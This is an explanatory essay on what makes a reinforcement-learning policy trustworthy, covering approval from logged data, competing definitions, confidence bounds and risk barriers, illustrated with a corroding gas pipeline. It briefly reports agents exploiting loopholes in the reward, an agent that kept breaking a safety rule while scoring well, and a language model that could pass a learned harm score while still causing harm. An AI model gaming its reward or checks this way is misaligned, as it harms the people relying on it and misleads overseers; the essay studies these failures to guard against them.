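# What it means for a reinforcement-learning system to be trustworthy: definitions, risk barriers and measurement

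## Policies, logged data and the decision to deploy

Reinforcement learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns to make a series of decisions from the consequences of earlier ones. It suits tasks where people know what they want but not how to get it. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2024) gives the example of chess, where everyone knows what winning looks like but hardly anyone knows the best next move. Programs trained this way have beaten the world champion at Go and champion human drivers in a realistic racing simulator. Researchers want to apply the same methods to the work of pipeline operators and doctors, who also make long series of decisions whose effects arrive late. Someone then has to judge whether to put the learned decision rule into service, often with only a modest stock of records and no chance to try the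 rule out first.

### One pipeline, month by month

A gas pipeline that corrodes from the inside illustrates most of the terms used here. In *Trustable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Efficient Data Utilization*, a doctoral dissertation at the University of California, Los Angeles, Mahmoodzadeh Poornaki (2020) simulated one mile of such a pipe. A monthly inspection measures the depth of the corrosion, its length, and how fast it is deepening. These three numbers make up the state, the description of the situation on which the decision is based. The maintenance scheduler then picks one of five actions: do nothing, clean out the pipe ("pigging"), treat it with a corrosion inhibitor, coat the inside, or replace the section.

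The system receives a reward at the end of each month, a single number that scores what happened. In units of $10,000, each month that the pipe survives earns 5. Pigging costs 3.5, inhibitor 13, a coating 80 and a replacement 160. A leak costs 480 and a burst 1,760. An episode is one complete run, which here ends with a replacement, a failure or the thirtieth year.

The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode. In a short, three-month episode, the scheduler might do nothing in the first month (+5), order pigging in the second (+1.5) and do nothing in the third, when the pipe leaks (−480). The return is then −473.5, a loss of about $4.7 million. Most methods also discount later rewards a little. With a discount factor of 0.99 per month, the second reward is multiplied by 0.99 and the third by about 0.98, so the return is about −464.

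Judging by the return matters because a single month's reward can mislead. Applying a coating gives a reward of −75 that month, while doing nothing gives +5. But the coating stops corrosion for five years, and sixty months of survival give a total reward of 300.

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Under the expert rule Mahmoodzadeh Poornaki used for her pipeline, a moderately corroded pipe gets inhibitor with probability 0.75, pigging with 0.15, no treatment with 0.04, a coating with 0.04 and replacement with 0.02. This randomness resembles the variation among a company's engineers, who do not all make the same decision, and it produces records of several different actions in the same state. A policy's expected return is the average return it would produce over very many episodes.

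Most methods assume that the task is a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. What happens next must depend only on the present state and action, not on the history before them. The pipeline's state therefore includes the speed of corrosion, because two pipes with equally deep damage will corrode differently if one has a fresh coating. The simulation still fits this assumption only loosely, since coatings wear out after five years and the three numbers in the state do not show how old a coating is. Real systems fit it less well. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, 2019) lists nine obstacles to practical use, one of which is that operators almost never see the full state, which might include the wear on a motor or the build-up inside a pipe.

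### Learning by trial and learning from records

Reinforcement learning usually works by trial and error. The learning program, called the agent, follows its current policy for a while, records the results, shifts the policy towards actions that brought higher returns, and repeats the process. To find out whether a rarely used action is better than the one that currently looks best, the agent has to try it occasionally. Commonly, the agent takes the action that looks best most of the time and a random other one in a small share of cases. This does no harm in a simulated pipeline, but on a real one a crew would occasionally leave a badly corroded section alone because of a random draw.

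The alternative is to learn from records. In the arrangement that Levine, Kumar and colleagues describe in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), somebody collects the data once, the data stay fixed during training, and the policy meets the real system only when training is over. Two policies are then in play. The existing policy is the decision rule already in use, whether a controller or the habits of the staff, and it produced the logged data, the recorded episodes of states, actions and rewards. The new policy is the one that the program learned from those data and that somebody now proposes to put in its place. (Papers usually speak of the "behaviour policy" and the "evaluation" or "target" policy.)

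Nobody can tell from logged data what an untried action would have done, or check a guess by trying the action, as the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes. The expert rule for the pipeline, for example, always prescribes doing nothing when the corrosion has stopped, so its logs contain no replacements in that state. Levine and colleagues observe that many common methods can use another policy's data but often fail to learn well from such data alone. Violations of safety limits also tend to be very rare in a system's logs, according to Dulac-Arnold and colleagues, so an approver has little data on the cases where they would most want it.

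### Why success in games does not settle the matter

Much of the field's reputation comes from games, where none of this applies. Mahmoodzadeh Poornaki compared the data that game-playing agents needed around 2020 with what medicine could supply. A study that followed 10,000 patients for three years, with a monthly decision about medication, would yield 360,000 steps. The leading agents of the time needed more than 10 million steps to play Atari games at a human level. That is about 28 times as many, not the roughly two orders of magnitude she reports, but the gap is still wide given that a study of this size already counts as large.

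Agents can now learn games from less data. In *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026) gave their agents 100,000 steps on each of 26 Atari games, roughly two hours of play per game. The agents reached an overall score of 0.96, where 0 is random play and 1 is the average human. By number of steps alone, the patient study would now have more than enough data. But the game agents chose their own actions, could lose any number of times and could start again at once, whereas the patients' records would show only the treatments their doctors prescribed.

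The scoring also differs, because the figure of 0.96 is an average over the middle half of the results, excluding the best and worst quarters. This makes sense for comparing algorithms, since a few very easy games would otherwise dominate the average. But the worst quarter matters most to someone responsible for a pipeline or a hospital ward. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues similarly recommend that, in many real applications, evaluators examine the worst-case user and not just the average reward.

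Real systems also differ from games in ways that more data would not remove. Many exist in a single copy with no separate training environment, so every exploratory action affects the actual plant or patient. Often the agent cannot interact with the system while it learns, and must learn only from the logs of one reasonably good policy that has run for years. Owners usually refuse to try a new policy until there is evidence that it meets a minimum level of performance, and that evidence has to come from data gathered under a different policy. The standard test in games, running the policy and averaging its scores, is unavailable because the owners have not yet allowed the policy to run.

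*Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) attributes the racing victory partly to a highly faithful simulator, in which cars could crash without hurting anyone, and partly to a task that stayed essentially the same from training to the race. A phone app that decides when to send someone a health prompt has neither advantage. People who get badly timed prompts may delete the app, which ends the data collection, and within a few years the technology and its users change enough that findings from the old data become less reliable.

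### Trust and trustworthiness

A good demonstration can make people willing to use a policy whether or not it deserves their trust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust* treats trust as an attitude and trustworthiness as a property of the one trusted. Trust involves risk, because nobody would need it if the outcome were guaranteed. Psychologists make the same distinction between trust and trustworthiness, according to the review *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025), and both disciplines tie trust to a situation or task. For example, a person can trust a colleague with the accounts but not with the car.

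Trust in a learned policy is a person's willingness to rely on it at some risk. Trustworthiness is a property of the system, meaning that it meets a stated requirement under stated conditions. People can easily trust a system that is not trustworthy or distrust one that is. An engineer who has watched a policy run smoothly for six months may trust it although it has never been through a hard winter, while a colleague with bad memories of an earlier system may distrust a policy that meets every requirement. A staff questionnaire would measure only trust.

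Some philosophers would say that people can only rely on a policy, not trust it. On Annette Baier's view, trust is something that others can betray, whereas a broken alarm clock merely disappoints, and a decision rule has no goodwill to withhold. This distinction matters little to the approval decision, since a bad policy does the same damage whether people trust it or only rely on it. An approver will find the encyclopedia's distinction more useful. It separates justified trust, which rests on good evidence, from well-grounded trust, whose object really is trustworthy. An approver can insist on good evidence, but that evidence will sometimes favour a policy that later fails, so it helps to know how often this happens.

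### What a confidence level promises

Evidence about a new policy is often an estimate of its expected return, computed from logged data. A different set of episodes from the same pipeline would have given a somewhat different estimate, so analysts can also report a lower confidence bound. This bound is computed so that the true expected return lies above it with a stated probability, called the confidence level, which is commonly 95%.

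Suppose the existing policy is known to earn an average of 100 per episode, and the new one is estimated to earn 130, with a 95% lower bound of 90. The estimate supports switching to the new policy, but the lower bound doesn't, because the data are also consistent with the new policy being slightly worse than the existing one.

The 95% means that if analysts apply the method to many sets of data, the true value will lie above the bound in 95% of cases, as Greenland, Senn and colleagues explain in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (2016). It does not show whether any particular bound is correct. People often misread the percentage as describing a single result. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of 55 studies, found such errors even among people with advanced statistical training.

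The guarantee also holds only if the assumptions behind the calculation hold, including that nobody picked the result because it looked good. If a team trains twenty policies, computes a 95% bound for each and shows the approver only the highest, on average one of the twenty bounds will be too high, and the one the approver sees is a likely candidate.

A bound on the expected return also does not limit the damage in any single episode. In the pipeline example, one burst counts as much as 352 months of survival, so a policy could have a good average return and still, very rarely, result in a burst pipe.

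### The questions for whoever approves a policy

Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez give practitioners a checklist that covers requirements and constraints first, then the available data, simulators and experts, and then training and a safety layer that can override the agent. An approver needs to ask questions in a similar order, because the later answers depend on the earlier ones.

1. What must the policy do, and in what conditions? Researchers have proposed competing definitions of a trustworthy policy, and the approver has to choose one. The reward also needs checking against the real purpose of the task.
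2. Which actions must the policy never take, whatever return they promise? This has to come before any estimate. Forbidding an action changes the policy, and an estimate made earlier would describe a different one.
3. What expected return do the logged data support, and with what lower confidence bound? The approver should also ask whether the logs contain enough cases of the actions that the new policy favours.
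4. How high must the bound be before the new policy replaces the existing one? The approver should fix the figure before anyone has seen the results.
5. Does the policy still behave acceptably in simulation when conditions differ from those in the logs?
6. Can the people who work with the policy tell when to overrule it, and who will watch it in service? *Trustworthy AI Software Engineers* (2026) argues that nobody can establish the trustworthiness of a programming agent once and for all. The same goes for a maintenance policy on an ageing pipe.

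## Choosing a definition of trustworthy

A trustworthy policy meets a stated requirement under stated conditions, but researchers disagree about what the requirement should be. An approver who adopts one definition without looking at the others may accept a policy that fails most of the others. Showing that a policy meets them also takes different evidence for different definitions, and logged data cannot always provide it.

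### Trustworthy to a contract

Jacovi and Miller (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, give the most general definition. A system is trustworthy to a contract if it can keep that contract. The contract is whatever behaviour people are counting on. The contract may be implicit, but they argue that people must make it explicit before they can usefully discuss trust in the system.

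The contract includes the context in which the system is used. A model that classifies medical samples may do well on samples like those it learned from and badly on samples with unusual features, although its task looks the same. A contract for a pipeline policy that says only "prevents leaks" is therefore incomplete. An approver could more easily check "fewer than one leak per fifty 30-year runs, on dry gas lines with monthly inspections".

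Even a contract as simple as "gives correct answers" needs spelling out. Jacovi and Miller imagine a model that answers yes-or-no questions correctly half the time, which is no better than chance. If an explanation of the model shows that it is usually right about one group of loan applicants and usually wrong about another, a loan officer can tell when to rely on it, even though its overall accuracy has not changed.

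They also call a person's trust warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it. Suppose that engineers trust a maintenance policy because its software has a polished display. They would trust a worse policy just as much if it had the same display, so their trust is unwarranted even if the policy is excellent. The philosophers' notion of well-grounded trust is less demanding, since it only requires that the trusted thing deserve the trust. Jacovi and Miller suggest testing directly for warranted trust by measuring people's trust, making the system better or worse, and measuring again. The size of the change in trust shows how much of it was warranted.

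Test results are evidence that a system will keep its contract only if the test cases resemble those it will meet in service, conditions do not change much between testing and service, and a good score means that the system can keep that contract.

This definition works for any system, but it leaves the approver to decide what the contract should contain. It also doesn't specify how likely the system must be to keep the contract. The other definitions supply some of these missing details.

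### At least as good as the existing policy

Mahmoodzadeh Poornaki wrote her definition for a system that already has a decision rule and a stock of logged data. A new policy is trustworthy ("trustable", in her wording) if it meets two conditions:

1. It does not show undesirable behaviour in order to achieve a better return.
2. It is at least as good as the existing policy, with high confidence. "Good" here means expected return.

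An earlier chapter of the dissertation omits "with high confidence" from the second condition. Only the version that includes the phrase is usable, because no one can be certain from a limited set of records which of two policies has the higher expected return.

Undesirable behaviour covers actions that an expert has declared unsafe in a given state (the hazard zone) and actions that nobody took in that state in the logs (the unknown zone). Mahmoodzadeh Poornaki considers it safer to exclude known risks outright than to rely on reward penalties, even though large enough penalties would in principle make the hazard zone unnecessary. She argues that people still set rewards by trial and error, and that a designer may not foresee an unwanted way of earning a high return until the agent has found it.

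To check the definition from records, her method assumes that the state is fully observable, the list of actions is finite, every episode ends, and the environment stays the same. The last assumption is hard to meet for equipment that ages or patients whose treatments change, but without it, past data could not guide future decisions.

The test she uses for the second condition is also weaker than the condition. She approves a new policy if its estimated return and lower confidence bound are both at least as high as the existing policy's. Suppose the existing policy has an estimate of 100 and a bound of 90, and the new one has 101 and 91. The new policy passes, although the data barely distinguish the two.

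The definition restricts actions but sets no limit on how often things go wrong, so a policy could avoid every forbidden action and still lead to more burst pipes than the owner would accept.

### Limits that the user chooses

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, let the user decide what counts as going wrong. Their requirement is

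Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

Here D is the data, a is the learning algorithm, and a(D) is the policy the algorithm learns from those data. The user chooses g, a measure of undesirable behaviour on which any value above zero is unacceptable, and δ, the highest acceptable probability that the algorithm returns an unacceptable policy. Algorithms that meet this requirement are called Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*.

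δ limits the probability that the algorithm returns an unacceptable policy, and it is easy to confuse with the policy's own failure rate. If an owner will accept failures in at most 2% of episodes, that figure belongs in g, which becomes the policy's failure rate minus 0.02. If δ is 0.05, then over many possible data sets the algorithm would return a policy that breaks the 2% limit at most 5% of the time.

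For reinforcement learning, Thomas and colleagues compare the new policy with the existing one. The user might score each episode −1 if something undesirable happened and 0 if not. Then g is the new policy's rate of undesirable episodes minus the existing policy's. If the new policy's rate is 8% and the existing policy's is 5%, g is 0.03 and the new policy is unacceptable. Users have to recognise a bad outcome, but they don't need to know which policies would cause it. For example, a doctor can mark the days on which a patient's blood sugar fell too low without knowing which insulin pump settings would make such days more common.

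Some older methods guarantee, with high probability, that the return will not fall. Thomas and colleagues treat these as a special case in which a lower return is the only undesirable behaviour, and they consider it too narrow because harm can increase without the return falling. Their experiment supports this. They used a detailed simulator of human metabolism to train algorithms to choose how much insulin a person with type 1 diabetes should inject before a meal. A standard algorithm often proposed policies that made low blood sugar more common, even though its reward penalised low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials. This result is also good evidence for Mahmoodzadeh Poornaki's decision not to rely on penalties alone.

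UMass' *AI Safety*, a page for general readers, explains that the guarantee is a probability because an algorithm that needed certainty could never act. If a user asks for too much, such as a very high probability from very little data, the algorithm has to report that it found no solution.

An approver needs enough data to estimate g and some influence over how the policy is trained. A Seldonian algorithm can provide guarantees for the policies it returns but, as *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) points out, it cannot regulate a policy that someone else has already trained. An approver who receives a finished policy from a supplier could test it on fresh data, but could then only accept or reject it.

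Thomas and colleagues state that their framework does not address undesirable behaviour that the user never considered. The guarantee also does not hold under conditions unlike those that produced the data.

### Robustness, safety and generalizability

*Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities*, a survey by Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), focuses on changed conditions. It defines trustworthy reinforcement learning by three properties and gives a formula for each.

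- Robustness is good performance in the worst case. The designer lists the ways in which sensor readings, actions, rewards or the system's responses might differ from what the agent expects. The aim is to find the policy π that achieves max over π of min over U of J(π, U), where U is any item on the list and J is the expected return.
- Safety is a limit on harm, which a separate cost measures. The designer looks for the highest expected return among policies whose expected total cost per episode is at most κ. A stricter version applies the limit to every single step.
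- Generalizability is good performance in environments that differ from the training environments. For example, a self-driving car should cope with other cities, seasons and kinds of weather.

Of the three formulas, only the one for safety includes a pass mark. The other two define quantities to maximise, and even the best achievable worst-case return may be unacceptable. An approver would have to set a minimum worst-case return and a minimum score in the new environments, and decide which disturbances and environments to include.

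The usual safety formula limits the average cost, so it can still allow rare disasters. A disaster with a cost of 100 that happens in 1% of episodes adds only 1 to the expected cost. Mahmoodzadeh Poornaki also objects that many real safety rules are hard to express as a cost, and that constraints of this type do not prevent fatal consequences in the short term.

Robustness is also hard to prove. When Xu and colleagues wrote their survey, the available certificates covered only narrow kinds of disturbance, such as small changes to the agent's input. The survey's definition nevertheless covers conditions missing from the logged data, which a bound computed from that data cannot. For example, if the logs contain no hard winter, a 95% bound computed from them does not apply to one.

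### The probability of choosing the best action

Chen and Paternain (2024), in *Random Policy Enables In-Context Reinforcement Learning within Trust Horizons*, define trustworthiness much more narrowly, as the probability that their procedure for labelling training data picks the best action. They wanted to train a model that can handle new tasks from examples in its input, without further training. This required many situations labelled with the best action, but they had no expert policy to provide the labels. Instead, for each situation, they tried each action in turn, continued with random actions for a fixed number of steps, and chose as the label the action that led to the highest return.

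An exact definition allows an exact calculation. In the simplest tasks, the agent chooses once among several options that pay random rewards. If rewards lie between −B and B, and the best option beats the next best by an average of d, Chen and Paternain's theorem gives the number of trials that each option needs:

N ≥ (8B² / d²) × log((1 + √(1 − δ)) / δ)

Reaching 95% trustworthiness takes 118 trials of each option when there are two options, rewards are between −1 and 1, and the difference is 0.5. If the difference is 0.1, it takes 2,941 trials of each. The formula ignores the number of options, although each extra option adds another chance for an inferior one to look best by luck.

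Tasks with a series of decisions need the further assumption that the best action when random actions follow is also the best when ideal actions follow. This holds in the mazes that Chen and Paternain studied, where the only reward comes from reaching a single goal, but they acknowledge that it does not hold in general. In medicine, for example, an operation may be the right choice only if competent aftercare follows.

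The definition suits labelling training examples, but it would serve an approver badly. The procedure requires trying every action, which a pipeline owner will not allow. The definition also counts every mistake equally. In the pipeline simulation, using inhibitor when a cleaning would have been enough wastes $95,000, while doing nothing in the month before a burst can cost $17.6 million. Small error rates also add up over a long episode. If its errors were independent, a policy with a 99% chance of choosing the best action each month would get all 360 months right less than 3% of the time. Most of those errors might be trivial, but the definition doesn't distinguish trivial errors from serious ones.

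### Three policies compared

An invented example shows how much the choice of definition matters. The existing policy earns an average return of 50 per episode, and a team proposes three replacements.

| | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated mean return | 60 | 52 | 49 |
| 95% lower bound on the mean | 55 | 35 | 47 |
| Episodes that end in failure | 8% | 1% | 0% |
| **Rule: mean higher than 50** | Pass | Pass | Fail |
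| **Rule: failures at most 2%** | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| **Rule: lower bound at least 50** | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| **Rule: lower bound at least 45** | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| **Rule: failures at most 2% and lower bound at least 45** | Fail | Fail | Pass |

Policy A clearly earns more than the existing policy, but it fails in one episode out of twelve. Policy B passes the rules on the mean and on failures, which most people would check first, but its lower bound is low, so the data are also consistent with a much lower return.

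Only policy C passes the combined rule, even though its estimated return is lower than the existing policy's. By setting the bound at 45, the approver has agreed to risk losing up to 5 points of return per episode. Whether that is sensible depends on the existing policy's failure rate, which is not in the table. If the existing policy fails in 5% of episodes, giving up about one point of return to avoid those failures may be worthwhile. If it never fails, there is no reason to switch to C, even though C passes. Raising the bound to 50 while keeping the failure limit would exclude all three policies, and the existing one would stay.

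Mahmoodzadeh Poornaki's test also requires a lower bound on the existing policy's return. Suppose that bound is 46. Policy A then passes the test on return, B fails because its lower bound is too low, and C fails because its estimated mean is below 50. Her ban on undesirable actions would rule out A only if its failures came from actions that an expert had forbidden or that nobody had tried. If they came from familiar, permitted actions, A would count as trustworthy despite its 8% failure rate.

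Under Thomas and colleagues' definition, the answer depends on the limits the user sets, and any of the five rules could be such a limit. In Jacovi and Miller's terms, each rule is a separate contract, so policy A can be trustworthy to a contract about return but not to one about failures. The table has no results for changed conditions, so it cannot show how the policies would do on Xu and colleagues' definition.

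The failure rates need the same caution as the returns. If policy C ran 100 times in a perfect simulator without failing, its true failure rate could still be almost 3%, at the 95% confidence level. It would take 149 runs without a failure to show that the rate is below 2% at the same confidence level. Combining rules also weakens the guarantee. If the failure limit and the bound on return each hold with 95% confidence, the confidence that both hold may be as low as 90%. An early version of the Seldonian work, *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), offers a way to avoid this by writing both requirements as a single constraint with one overall probability.

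### Objections and replies

"No worse than the existing policy" is a low standard when the existing policy is poor. If the existing policy fails in 10% of episodes, policy A, which fails in 8%, passes a rule that forbids any increase in failures. The same problem can arise when an algorithm finds no solution. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) applies the Seldonian definition to language models and counts "no solution found" as a safe result. The practitioner may then go back to the original model, which may itself be unsafe.

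But rejecting policy A would leave the owner with a policy that fails even more often. Comparing the two policies is the right way to decide whether to switch, but the approver needs a fixed limit to decide whether either is good enough to run. The Seldonian definition allows such a limit, and Chittepu and colleagues set a fixed tolerance for harm instead of comparing their model with its predecessor. The approver should apply the limit to the existing policy as well. If that policy violates the limit, keeping it is not a safe fallback, and the owner may need to return to manual control or shut the system down.

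A list of desirable properties has a different problem, which is that it gives no rule for choosing between them when they conflict. Xu and colleagues note that a safer agent may avoid situations with high rewards, that a policy made robust to disturbances may perform worse in ordinary conditions, and that training for many tasks may weaken performance on each one. In 2022 they described the right balance as an open problem.

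A single score that combines return and failures can rank the policies differently depending on the weight given to failures. Subtracting 1 point of return for each percentage point of failures gives the three policies scores of 52, 51 and 49, so A ranks first. Subtracting 2 points gives 44, 50 and 49, so B ranks first. Few owners could say with any confidence whether the right figure is 1 or 2. Thomas and colleagues similarly complain that balancing such terms takes extensive knowledge of the field or further data analysis.

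Separate minimum standards avoid this. The approver sets a limit for each property, then picks the policy with the highest return among those that meet every limit. The properties can still conflict, and sometimes no policy will meet all the limits. For example, several common definitions of fairness cannot all hold at once. When that happens, somebody has to relax a particular limit openly, which is better than leaving the decision to a weight in a formula.

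The hardest objection to answer is that a contract covers only what somebody thought to write down. *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues, 2022) argues that nobody can demonstrate trustworthiness without a specification, but also shows how hard specifications are to write. For example, under the UK Highway Code, drivers should move back to the left as soon as they can after overtaking, but not "cut in". Learner drivers spend much of their training on such special cases, and no one has written them all out for a machine. Much of what medical experts know has also never been written down systematically.

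Measurement can be inadequate even when the written requirement is sound. Chittepu and colleagues want to limit a language model's harmful answers, but they measure harm with scores from a second model, trained on people's comparisons of pairs of answers. Their guarantee applies to those scores. If the second model fails to detect some kind of harm, the language model could pass the test and still cause it.

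A written contract is still needed, because an approver cannot test a requirement that nobody has stated, but these problems are a reason to ask less of the person writing it. Marking bad episodes after the fact takes less foresight than describing every bad outcome in advance, although it only works for outcomes that appear in the logs or in a simulation. Mahmoodzadeh Poornaki's ban on untried actions takes even less foresight, since nobody has to predict what harm an unfamiliar action might do. However, it does not protect against familiar actions that become dangerous in a new sequence.

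## Setting limits on what the policy may do

A risk barrier removes or restricts risky actions regardless of their expected return. Mahmoodzadeh Poornaki's ban on untried actions is one example. Other barriers use an expert's list of forbidden actions, a cap on costs or on the worst outcomes, or a model of where each action may lead. The barriers require different amounts of prior knowledge, and each fails to prevent some kinds of harm.

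### Why a penalty may not be enough

A policy that maximises expected return will risk a bad outcome whenever the gain is larger than the expected penalty. Suppose that skipping a check saves 6 points and leads to an accident one time in a hundred, and that the penalty for an accident is 500 points. The expected penalty is 5 points, so the best policy always skips the check. A penalty of 700 points would prevent this, but only if the estimated accident rate is right. If the rate estimated from the logs is too low, at one accident in two hundred, the expected penalty comes out at 3.5 points and the policy skips the check again.

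Agents also exploit loopholes in the reward, which *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018) gave as a reason for using explicit constraints. And some requirements don't translate into penalties. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes a simple task in which no weighted sum of rewards can produce the best policy. In an invented example, an inspector must make at least 40% of visits to each of two sites, A and B. If one site carries a higher reward, the best policy always goes there. If the rewards are equal, every split earns the same, including one that never visits B. No choice of weights enforces the 40% minimum, but it can be written directly as a constraint.

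An agent can also score well while continuing to cause harm. In one experiment in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent had to cross a slippery grid without sliding into lava. Without a barrier, its reward settled at a reasonable level, but it kept breaking the safety rule throughout training.

### Forbidden actions and untried actions

The simplest barrier sets an action's probability to zero. For the hazard zone, the rule is

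π(a | s) = 0 if s is in H(a)

Here π is the new policy and H(a) is the hazard zone of action a, the states in which an expert forbids a. In the pipeline simulation, the pipe leaks once corrosion has eaten through 80% of the wall, so an expert might forbid "do nothing" in every state where corrosion exceeds 60%. The ban holds no matter how high the program's estimated return from waiting is. It does not cover dangers that the expert overlooked.

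For the unknown zone, the rule is

π(a | s) = 0 if the existing policy never takes a in s

This version requires the existing policy to be a written rule. Often it is only the habits of the staff, and the logs are the only record of it. Mahmoodzadeh Poornaki then groups the logged states by the action that people took in them, and measures how far the current state lies from the nearest one in each group:

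d(s, a) = √((s₁ − n₁)² + (s₂ − n₂)² + …)

π(a | s) = 0 if d(s, a) > θ

Here n is the nearest logged state in which someone took action a, the subscripts index the measurements, and θ is a threshold the user chooses.

The choice of θ depends on the units. If the nearest logged use of an inhibitor was on a defect 4 mm deep and 100 mm long, a defect 4 mm deep and 103 mm long is at a distance of 3, and one 6.5 mm deep and 100 mm long is at a distance of 2.5. With θ at 2.8, the rule would forbid inhibitor on the first defect, which is almost identical to the logged one, and permit it on the second, which is close to leaking because the simulated pipe's wall is 8.5 mm thick. The user therefore has to rescale the measurements so that equal distances mean roughly equal differences in risk.

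Any such rule assumes that what was safe in one state is probably safe in a similar one. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) makes the same assumption for an agent that can consult a mentor. Some such assumption is hard to avoid because, as *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) points out, exactly the same state never occurs twice in the real world. But guarantees based on the distance between states typically get exponentially worse as the number of measurements grows. If each measurement has ten distinguishable levels, three measurements give 1,000 combinations and ten give 10 billion. A rule that works for a pipe with three measurements may therefore have almost no similar states to draw on for a patient with thirty.

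The unknown zone also does not depend on how earlier trials ended. A single logged trial is enough to permit an action, even if a burst followed, unless the hazard zone excludes that action.

### What happens to the remaining probabilities

After the bans, the remaining probabilities no longer add up to 1, so Mahmoodzadeh Poornaki divides each by their sum, which keeps their proportions. In *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) instead correct an existing policy by splitting the banned actions' probability equally among the permitted ones. In this invented example, the expert forbids doing nothing, and the logs contain no replacement in a similar state.

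| Action | Before the bans | In proportion | Equal split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Pigging | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Inhibitor | 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.45 |
| Coating | 0.05 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| Replacement | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |

The equal split makes a coating, the most expensive action still permitted, twice as likely as the proportional rule does. Neither rule takes into account whether the remaining actions are any good. If the trained policy gives a banned action a probability of 0.98 and the only permitted action 0.02, both rules raise the permitted action's probability to 1.

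Mahmoodzadeh Poornaki applies the bans after training. The program may therefore steer towards a state because a certain action there would earn a high reward, even though the ban blocks that action in that state.

When no action is left, her system reports an "unprecedented state" and hands the decision to a person, with a recommendation that respects the hazard zones but ignores the unknown zone. She intends this recommendation as guidance on where to gather new data. An approver should make sure that staff understand it that way, because the system has no relevant experience in such states. The expert must also permit at least one action in every state. Otherwise the program has nothing to recommend, and the rescaling formula divides zero by zero.

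### Limits on average cost

Bans work on single actions. A constrained Markov decision process instead limits the total harm over an episode, and it is the standard form of the safety definition in Xu and colleagues' survey. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

where J_r is the expected total reward, J_c is the expected total cost and d is the limit. When a program learns only from logs, designers often add a second constraint that keeps the new policy close to the existing one, as Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, explain:

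D(π ‖ π_b) ≤ ε

Here π_b is the existing policy, D measures how much the two policies differ, and ε is the largest difference allowed. Because the limit applies only to the total difference across states, a policy can meet it and still be dangerous in a few of them.

A program that learns from logs has to estimate the cost of a policy that nobody has run, and it often gets this wrong. Keswani and colleagues compared several methods on 26 simulated tasks from DSRL, a public collection of logged data for robot control, navigation and driving. Four of the methods aim to keep the average cost below a limit, and they did so on 12, 10, 2 and 1 of the tasks. On all 12 of its successful tasks, the first method earned no more reward than the worst episode in the logs, which suggests that it stayed within the limit by achieving almost nothing.

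Keswani and colleagues' own method stayed within the limit on all 26 tasks. For each state, it estimates whether any policy could avoid a violation from then on. It pursues reward in states where this looks possible and aims only to reduce the violation in the others. These estimates also come from limited data, and Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that the method reduces violations without eliminating them. The benchmark measures average cost, so the result does not show that every state was safe.

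### Limits on the worst outcomes

To stop good episodes from hiding bad ones, a designer can limit the average of the worst outcomes. This average is the conditional value at risk, or CVaR. For a total cost X, *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines it as

CVaR_α(X) = E[X | X ≥ q]

where α is the chosen share of worst cases and q is the cost that marks where they begin. For returns, the worst cases are the lowest values. Readers should check which way a paper counts, because *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026) writes the same worst 5% as α = 0.95.

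Suppose a policy returns 100 in each of 95 episodes and −1,000 in each of another 5. Its mean return is (9,500 − 5,000) / 100 = 45, and the average of its worst 5% is −1,000. A second policy that returns 40 every time has a lower mean but a worst-5% average of 40. An approver who looks only at the mean would choose the first policy, while one who requires a worst-5% average of at least 0 would reject it.

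CVaR depends heavily on the share of episodes included. The worst 10% of the first policy's episodes include five that return 100, which raises the average to −450. CVaR is also an average, so one very large loss can give the same value as several smaller ones. Four episodes at 0 and one at −5,000 average −1,000, as do five episodes at −1,000.

The main practical difficulty is the shortage of data, since 100 logged episodes leave only five from which to estimate the worst 5%. Training is also short of data because current methods discard a large proportion of the episodes, including the best ones, according to *Return Capping* (2025). The paper proposes capping high returns so that the program can learn from every episode. *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* uses extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that estimates very rare losses from moderately bad ones. This helps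 if the rare losses follow the same pattern as the moderate ones, but records of expensive months may reveal little about a burst pipe, which is a different kind of event.

### Shields

A shield checks each action before the system carries it out, and blocks or replaces any that is too risky according to a model of the system. The designer only has to name the states to avoid, and an algorithm works out which actions lead to them.

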